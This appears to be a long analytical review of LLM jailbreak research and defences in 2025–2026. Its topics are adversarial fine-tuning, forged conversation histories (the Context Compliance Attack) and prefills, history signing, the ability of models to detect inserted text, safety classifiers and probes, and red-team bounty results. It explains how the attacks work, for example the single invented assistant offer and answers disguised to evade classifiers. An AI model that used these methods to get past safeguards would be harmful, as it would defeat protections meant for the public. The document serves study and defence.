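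The 1,000-sample result applies to the 13 open-weight models in the study. With 100 or 200 samples, the attack had almost no effect on the open models tested. For the three hosted models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, the researchers used the full dataset of 52,000 samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe answers then fell from 99.6% to 54.0%.

Some models also became much less capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss got much worse at writing database queries, while the Gemma 2 models largely kept their performance. Mathematical reasoning declined more than performance on simpler tasks. Putting up to ten of the altered examples in the prompt did not weaken refusals at all, so in these tests the attack required changing the weights.

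Researchers are still looking for attacks that need less data. For the attack in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), the data must be cheap, contain nothing harmful or encoded, and look like an ordinary customer's request, and the model must stay useful afterwards.

### Auditing the finished model

A provider can examine the data and the model together, which makes a hidden trigger or code easier to find. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. The agent could read the training examples, question the model as it was before and after training, and run a standard set of harmful requests. If it noticed a code in the data, for example, it could write the harmful requests in that code and try them on both versions. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

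The researchers tested it on eight attacks, including Kazdan and colleagues', and five harmless training jobs. All the attacks had passed OpenAI's existing checks. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of attack audits it flagged at each allowed rate of false alarms on the harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
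|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly three times the detection rate for the standard requests alone. But each set of tools was tested on only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. With no false alarms, the detection rate falls to 6.2%. The slightly smaller set of tools looks more dependable, since its detection rate hardly changes.

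Even a low false-alarm rate could burden the provider. If one training job in 1,000 were an attack, then at the headline rates the provider would investigate about 18 honest customers for every attack it caught. Some of those false alarms might still be useful, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this.

### Screening answers and customers

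A provider can keep screening a fine-tuned model's answers after release, but how well this works depends heavily on the attack. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, Llama Guard cut the success rate of the obedient persona attack from 69% to 9%, but that of the agreeable openings attack only from 79% to 74%. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) shows that adversarial fine-tuning can also defeat newer classifiers based on language models.

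Providers can restrict customers as well as models. OpenAI can limit or block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious, and act against accounts that repeatedly upload suspicious training data. By December 2025, Microsoft required an Azure subscription and a particular user role for fine-tuning. The role helps an organisation control which of its staff can train models, but it is weak evidence of the organisation's intentions.

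### Who still offers fine-tuning

In January 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The models that customers can fine-tune have often been older or smaller than the companies' best. In 2025, FAR.AI could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku but no stronger Claude model. *Trojan-Speak* noted in March 2026 that the most capable models were still not available for unrestricted fine-tuning.

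OpenAI did not extend its fine-tuning service to its newer models. According to an April 2026 reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), another thread on OpenAI's forum, customers could not fine-tune the GPT-5 family, but OpenAI was not removing fine-tuning itself. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies a program to grade the model's answers, was available only for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

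About two weeks later, OpenAI began to close the self-serve fine-tuning service, starting with new customers. In July it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train models until January 6, 2027. OpenAI will keep running their fine-tuned models until it retires the underlying ones. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027.

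OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. Tessl, a software company, links it to better models that need less fine-tuning, and a customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The attacks may have played no part in the decision. Other providers may not have followed OpenAI. Microsoft's instructions still covered fine-tuning in December 2025, and Guo and colleagues report fine-tuning two Gemini models through Google in a January 2026 paper.

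## 2025 to 2026: checking who wrote the conversation history

A customer who cannot fine-tune a hosted model can still send it a false conversation history. Many-shot jailbreaking used dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges, but a single invented reply often works. In March 2025, Russinovich and Salem published the Context Compliance Attack, which works because many services accept whatever history the client sends.

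### One invented reply

The attacker mentions a sensitive subject, then adds an assistant message that the model never wrote. In it, the supposed assistant makes general remarks, offers to go further, and asks a yes-or-no question about the specific content the attacker wants. The attacker accepts the offer in her last message.

For the detective-novel model, the invented reply might describe the village where Roger Ackroyd lived, offer to discuss the ending, and ask whether the user would like the murderer's name. The user then answers "yes". The real request appears only in the assistant text, so a filter that checks only the latest user message will miss it, as with Crescendo.

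Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, from a recipe for ricin to an expletive-filled rant about inflation. They made up to five attempts at each task, counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2 Flash complied with all 11 tasks, and OpenAI's o1 complied with six. Only the two Llama 2 models refused everything. Most successes came on the first attempt, although explicit sexual writing took up to five attempts on some models.

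Counting the best of five attempts favours the attacker, but it probably explains little of the result because most successes came on the first attempt. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because some models may write a fight scene or an angry rant without any attack, and Russinovich and Salem did not test plain requests for comparison. Models are much less likely to help with ransomware or methamphetamine when asked plainly, and most of them did so under the attack.

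The many-shot experiments did not show whether a model will act consistently with a promise about the current request. Here one invented offer was enough to make 16 models comply. The offer contained no example of a harmful request with its answer, so self-consistency fits the result better than in-context learning does. Russinovich and Salem did not try the same words under a different label, so it is unclear how much the assistant label contributed.

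The paper does not explain why Llama 2 resisted. False assistant text can still affect it, since short prefills often worked on the 7B model. One possible reason is that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, which the model still writes itself after a fabricated turn. This can only be part of the explanation, because the other 16 models also wrote their own openings and complied.

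### Storing or signing the history

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. In the first, the provider keeps the conversation on its own servers and the client sends only the new message, so the client cannot rewrite the assistant's side. In a post on Microsoft's website, Russinovich notes that Copilot and ChatGPT already work this way and are not susceptible to the attack. The drawback is the storage cost, and he recommends keeping only a limited amount of history.

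In the second remedy, the client keeps the conversation but the provider signs it. Russinovich and Salem do not specify a scheme, but a simple one would work as follows. Let $m_1, \dots, m_n$ be the messages so far, ending with the model's latest reply, and let $k$ be a secret key that only the provider has. The provider returns the reply with a signature:

$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m_1, \dots, m_n)$$

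The client's next request contains the old messages, $\sigma_n$ and the new user message. The provider checks that the signature matches the old messages. If the client has changed a word or inserted a reply, the check fails, and the client cannot make a new signature without $k$. The provider stores only the key, which takes less storage than keeping every chat.

The signature has to cover the whole sequence of messages. If the provider signed each reply separately, a customer could combine genuine replies from several conversations into one that never happened.

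Either remedy, if strictly applied, would also stop legitimate uses of an editable history. Developers write sample exchanges to show a model the format they want, shorten long conversations to save money, and move conversations from one company's model to another's. Neither remedy would stop a user who types a whole false dialogue into one message, or one who gradually leads the model to comply by asking real questions, as in Crescendo.

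For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model itself so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. This seems hard to make work in practice, because someone who runs a downloaded model controls the whole system, including whatever would sign the model's genuine replies, and could probably retrain the model to accept unsigned histories.

### The end of prefills

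Prefills are easier to block, because a service can recognise one without knowing who wrote it, by checking whether the last message in the request has the assistant role. From Claude 4.6 onwards, Anthropic returns an error for such requests. Customers who want a particular format can instead use structured outputs, which force the answer to follow a schema, or put an instruction in the system prompt, which does not guarantee how the answer will start.

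Anthropic's guide gives no reason for the change, but it suggests alternatives for people who used prefills for various goals, including "fewer refusals". Anthropic is phasing out the models that still accept prefills. By December 2026, it had retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI has been more open about its reasons. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who turned down a request for prefills because the feature is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

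In 2026, Do also measured how often prefills work when a service accepts them. He reports testing 11 models, but his results list ten. He sent each model 420 probes, pairing 14 versions of the attack with 30 requests for malicious code or for the model's hidden system prompt. The prefill reached seven of the models.

| Model | Where it ran | Successes out of 420 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
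| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft | 2 | 0.5% |

The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, scored zero because the service rejected the requests before they reached the model. Llama's zero came from Amazon's Bedrock service, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis reached 77.1% on the same model with an ordinary agreeable opening. OpenAI's own interface blocks prefills for GPT-4o, but the Microsoft route that Trend Micro used let them through.

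Trend Micro produced these figures with a scanner it sells. They are much lower than Li and colleagues' 48.7% for a fixed prefill on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models, requests and versions of the attack all differ. Some of the successes also look minor. A system prompt is not harmful in the way a weapon recipe is, and the malicious code in one published example only displays a pop-up message. Two successes in 420 on GPT-4o-mini do not show that the prefill had any effect, because there is no success rate for the same requests sent without it.

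Most of the successes came from versions of the attack that combined both kinds of false assistant text, first a fabricated turn in which the assistant agreed to a permissive role and then a prefill. GPT-4o never complied when the opening simply agreed to help, but it sometimes did when the attack presented the request as a formatting task.

Do recommends that services reject any request that ends with an assistant message. That rule stops prefills but not the Context Compliance Attack, which ends with the user's "yes". Anthropic still allows customers to write the earlier assistant messages.

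### Anthropic's prefix check

Anthropic verifies part of the history on its newer models. Claude may reason before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails unless the customer has asked the API to drop the block.

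Anthropic introduced this prefix check with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). At first the check applied by default only to accounts created on or after August 31. Anthropic used the same rule for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which followed in September and October. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that older accounts using that model get the error only if they request it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, enforce the check for every account.

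Anthropic's stated reason for the check is to prevent distillation, not jailbreaks. Distillation means training another model on Claude's output, in this case without permission. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent this, but a user could alter earlier messages to get Claude to print the reasoning in readable form. The company started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there, often in campaigns that used thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards, but that safety concern is about the other model, not about what Claude itself will answer.

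Any protection against false history is therefore a side effect, and it is partial. If a customer rewrites an early message in a real conversation and returns a later thinking block, the API detects the edit. A conversation written from scratch contains no thinking blocks, so the API has nothing to check. The API also answers from the edited messages if the customer has chosen to have mismatched blocks dropped.

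The check is also limited to what comes before a block. In a developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic tells customers that they can add a turn from another company's model at the end of a conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. The check thus shows that a piece of reasoning is still in its original context, but not that Claude wrote every earlier reply, which a signature on the full history would show.

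Even this limited check made work for developers, which suggests full signing would make more. Many programs rewrite earlier turns to shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools, and Anthropic had to offer other ways to do each of these. A developer who deletes a password from the history must also delete every thinking block after the password first appears. Claude then works without that reasoning, which can make it produce many more tokens, and the customer pays for them.

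One of the replacements does use a signature. Since September 14, 2026, customers have been able to ask the API to summarise older messages. The API returns the summary in a signed block that replaces those messages. The signature can show that the summary came from the API, but the customer supplied the messages that went into it.

For four models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also allows only the account that generated a thinking block, or a linked account, to reuse it. If another account sends the block, the API removes it and Claude answers without that reasoning. This keeps private information in a leaked transcript from reaching strangers, and makes it harder for someone banned for distillation to continue from a new account.

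Anthropic came closer to Russinovich and Salem's first remedy on November 2, 2026, when it launched message threads in beta. With a thread, the API keeps the conversation, and each later request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so threads need little storage. Anthropic offers them to make requests smaller and responses faster. Customers can still send a full history instead.

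### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default. Developers can also create a conversation object, which this limit does not cover, or switch storage off and send the history themselves. Even when the history is stored, OpenAI charges for all the previous input tokens each time.

OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning by default, and asks developers who manage their own conversation history to send back everything the model produced. Its instructions describe this as a way to preserve context between requests, and do not mention a check like Anthropic's on the messages around the reasoning.

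Google attaches encrypted "thought signatures" to some of Gemini's output. Google's *Thought signatures* describes them as representations of the model's reasoning that help it continue a task. Despite the name, they do not authenticate the conversation. When Gemini 3 calls a function, such as a flight-status lookup, and bases its next step on the result, the request fails if the call's signature is missing.

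This requirement applies only to function calls made since the user's latest ordinary message, and Google does not validate signatures from earlier turns. A customer can also omit the signature on plain text without causing an error, so the requirement does not cover a fabricated turn that contains only text, as in the Context Compliance Attack. Google documents a way to skip validation for function calls that Gemini did not make, such as those in a conversation transferred from another model. It strongly discourages inserting such calls but allows it when a developer cannot avoid it.

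Google has gone furthest in making stored history the normal choice. According to Google's *Interactions API*, all new models and features will launch on the Interactions API. Developers can turn off its storage, and Google still fully supports the older interface. Like the other two companies, Google offers storage of the history on its servers as a convenience and doesn't require it for API access.

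### Whether a model recognises foreign text

A model might notice that its conversation history was forged even if the service does not check who wrote it. This is difficult to test with harmful requests, because a model may abandon a harmful answer without realising that somebody else began it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters.

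They used GPT-5 to write 1,527 questions of this kind and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the options. This was unfinished reasoning, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a user message asking for a final choice. To measure detection, they afterwards asked the model whether it had written all the assistant text itself, and allowed it only a one-line answer with no reasoning. They measured resistance separately by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text.

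When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the form. It never disowned text that it had really written. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of insertions detected} + \text{share of genuine text recognised}\right)$$

A model that always labelled the text as its own would score 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on inserted reasoning, because it detected about 35% of the insertions and recognised all the genuine text. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the insertions.

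The 9% figure was for complete earlier replies, which services still accept and which the Context Compliance Attack uses.

Detecting the text and resisting it often came apart. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Text inserted into Claude Opus 4.5's turn | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
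| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

When given a prefilled answer, the model often continued in the inserted direction but, when asked, identified the text as not its own. It more often returned to its usual preference after a fabricated turn, yet still attributed the invented reply to itself. A developer who measured only detection would therefore underestimate the model's resistance to fabricated turns and overestimate its resistance to prefills.

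Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference. Opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4 across the eight models. Detection in the Claude models depended more on the text's style. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. The rephrasing had almost no effect on resistance.

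A model's preferences about games are weak evidence of how it will respond to harmful requests, because refusal training also affects those responses. But if the pattern carries over, a model resists a false history mainly because the direction of the text conflicts with its preferences, and an attacker can make the forgery harder to detect by imitating the model's style.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models other than Claude also infer where a piece of text came from partly from its style, even when its role label indicates a different source. This fits the earlier many-shot result in which a model worked out who was speaking from labels such as "banana" and "orange". The finding also limits what checking role labels can achieve, because text in a user's message can still sound like the assistant.

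In more realistic tests, Wang and colleagues found that models relied on other superficial clues. In records of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, whoever had done it. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers removed the tags, the rates at which models claimed work as their own changed substantially.

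Opus 4.5 appeared to do much better when the earlier assistant turns described seriously harmful actions, disowning them 88% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of Claude behaving that way, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown harmful text it had written. It may have disowned the turns only because their content was harmful.

In another test, the researchers replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to spot the replacements. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because every model saw the same conversations, the test measured whether a model could notice a substitution, not whether it could recognize its own writing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replaced turn, and they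 rarely did.

Models detect insertions considerably better when asked in a different way. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning under the most favourable instructions that Wang and colleagues tried. A provider could warn the model about possible insertions before it answers. In their tests, such warnings helped models detect and resist insertions, but also made them more likely to deny writing text that was their own.

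## 2025 to 2026: classifiers around the model

Models rarely detect forged turns in their conversation history, and a model that has been jailbroken rarely refuses further requests. A company that hosts a model can instead use a safety classifier to monitor the exchange and stop it when harmful content appears.

### What a classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the model writes it and can cut it off partway. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. An activation classifier, or probe, reads the numbers that the guarded model computes as it processes the text.

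The classifiers that read text have their own weights and training. A prompt that gets the chat model to play an unrestricted character doesn't automatically work on them, because they label text rather than reply to it. The attacker also needs an answer that contains the harmful information in a form she can use, so an output classifier has something to detect. For example, the publisher of the detective-novel model could have a second model read each answer and block any that names the murderer. The name appears in the answer whether the user obtained it with a quiz excuse, a forged promise or a prefill.

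A probe is less independent because it relies on the guarded model's activations. Zhao and colleagues found that the model may still represent a request as harmful after a successful jailbreak, so the probe can still work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make such a weapon and could not check them herself.

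Training starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers learn to allow ordinary requests. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

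The output classifier gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. One version of the training uses the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The maximum matches how the service works, because later tokens cannot undo a decision to stop the answer.

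Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six. The researchers traced one apparent success to the surrounding software, which had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

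The prototype that people attacked for 3,000 hours refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. The researchers built a second version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it automatically on attacks held out from its training. The model refused more than 95% of these attacks with the new classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

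### How attacks adapted

Further testing found ways around a system that checks requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through harmless material and have the model reassemble them. Other attacks make the model disguise its answer, such as by using harmless names for sensitive chemicals. In the detective-novel example, a user might first have the model rename each character after a flower. If the answer then blames the tulip, a classifier without access to the request can't identify which character that is.

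Such disguises make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise could reduce the model's accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, then looked for designs that needed less compute. People again attacked each system, this time trying to get answers to eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

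| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through.

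In about 1,700 hours of work on the last system, nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions. Nobody found one for the third system during its bounty programme either, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement cannot come from the new design.

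### A probe as the first check

The last system is cheap because a second model reads only a small part of the traffic. A linear probe first computes a score at each token $t$ from the guarded model's activations $\psi_t$:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

The model has already computed $\psi_t$ to write its answer, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

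Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange. An answer that names the murderer may begin with the same paragraph about village life as one that doesn't. If the training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to be unsure about all such paragraphs. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$, and weight each position's share of the loss by

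$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a position that scores 2 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In an earlier test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, a probe on its own let about 1.4% of attacks succeed but flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. Those were stored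 attacks that nobody had adapted to the probe, and Nasr and colleagues' results show how much such a test can overstate a defence's strength.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures safeguards by the expert effort needed to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to get past, several hours rather than minutes. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

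AISI's later results do not show jailbreaks becoming steadily harder to find. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 shows that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had much more access than an ordinary user.

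The search for jailbreaks is now partly automated. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also used automated attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defences, and added activation classifiers for cybersecurity. For GPT-6 Astra, it also strengthened the model's own refusals, and the refusal rate on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks rose from 59% to 91.5%.

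Protection is much weaker outside the subjects that developers worry about most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The speaker attributes improvements in protection to developers' investment in safeguards, because greater capability alone does not make a model harder to jailbreak.

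Simple changes of wording can also still work. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 hosted and open-weight models. Handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and prompts that a model had converted into verse about 43%. Both succeeded much more often than similar requests in prose. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation would explain this if safety training contained few harmful requests in verse. The averages are of little use for judging classifiers, because they combine results for models from companies that use classifiers with results for models that have none.

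Safeguards also differ between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time, so it also matters whether the provider notices and blocks an account that keeps trying.

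### Claude Fable 5 and the export order

Cybersecurity is difficult for a classifier because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. For Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, between high-risk and benign, is low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and Anthropic blocks much of it on purpose.

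Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin. The classifier allows only requests that look clearly safe, so a jailbreak that misleads it slightly should unlock the low-risk work at most. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Users therefore still get an answer when a harmless request is blocked, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate.

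On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* both trace the export control order to a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

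The severity of the jailbreak is harder to judge. In Anthropic's comparison, every model tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities, so sending those requests to it would not have withheld the information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extremely strong, but that finding was about the safeguards as a whole, not this jailbreak.

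Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company expects people to find further jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

### A proof about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a mathematical proof of that impossibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, publicised the result in June 2026 as showing that for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it.

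The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form due to Gregory Chaitin. Suppose a policy forbids a set of prompts. The set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Suppose also that a checker accepts a statement only when it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Now choose a number $n$ and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt $x$:

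$$T(x):\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so $T$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Next, imagine a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T(x)$. It has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and some fixed instructions of length $c$. For large $n$,

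$$c + \log_2 n < n$$

For example, if $c$ is 1,000 and $n$ is 2,000, the program is about 1,011 bits long. If it ever printed a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than 2,000 bits, and $T$ would be false of that prompt. The program therefore never finds a proof, even though $T$ is true of infinitely many prompts, so there are truths the checker cannot verify.

But those truths concern how far a prompt can be compressed, while a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev treats a failure to determine the first as a failure to determine the second, without an argument connecting them. The search program even requires some way of listing the forbidden prompts. A guardrail that rejects every prompt is also a counterexample to the broad conclusion, since it is finite and nothing gets past it. A theorem about real guardrails would have to require that they let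 useful requests through. A classifier can also block a prompt on suspicion, without a proof, as happens with Fable 5's safety margin.

The main version of the theorem assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, whose inputs are limited. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, though it would be far too long for anyone to write or test. The second proof also splits into two cases. In one of them, $T$ is false, and the theorem holds only because no checker should verify a false statement.

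The conclusion may still be true of useful guardrails, and the testers' record supports it better than the proof does. Even then, we can know that a working prompt exists without knowing how hard it is to find. Both systems can fail, but attackers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's last system for one high-risk vulnerability, while AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find an exploit. In NIST's announcement he recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

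### Rating a jailbreak

Developers and outside testers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that in his experience companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, and decide for themselves whether and when to fix the problem.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft framework that rates only cybersecurity jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3.

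| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
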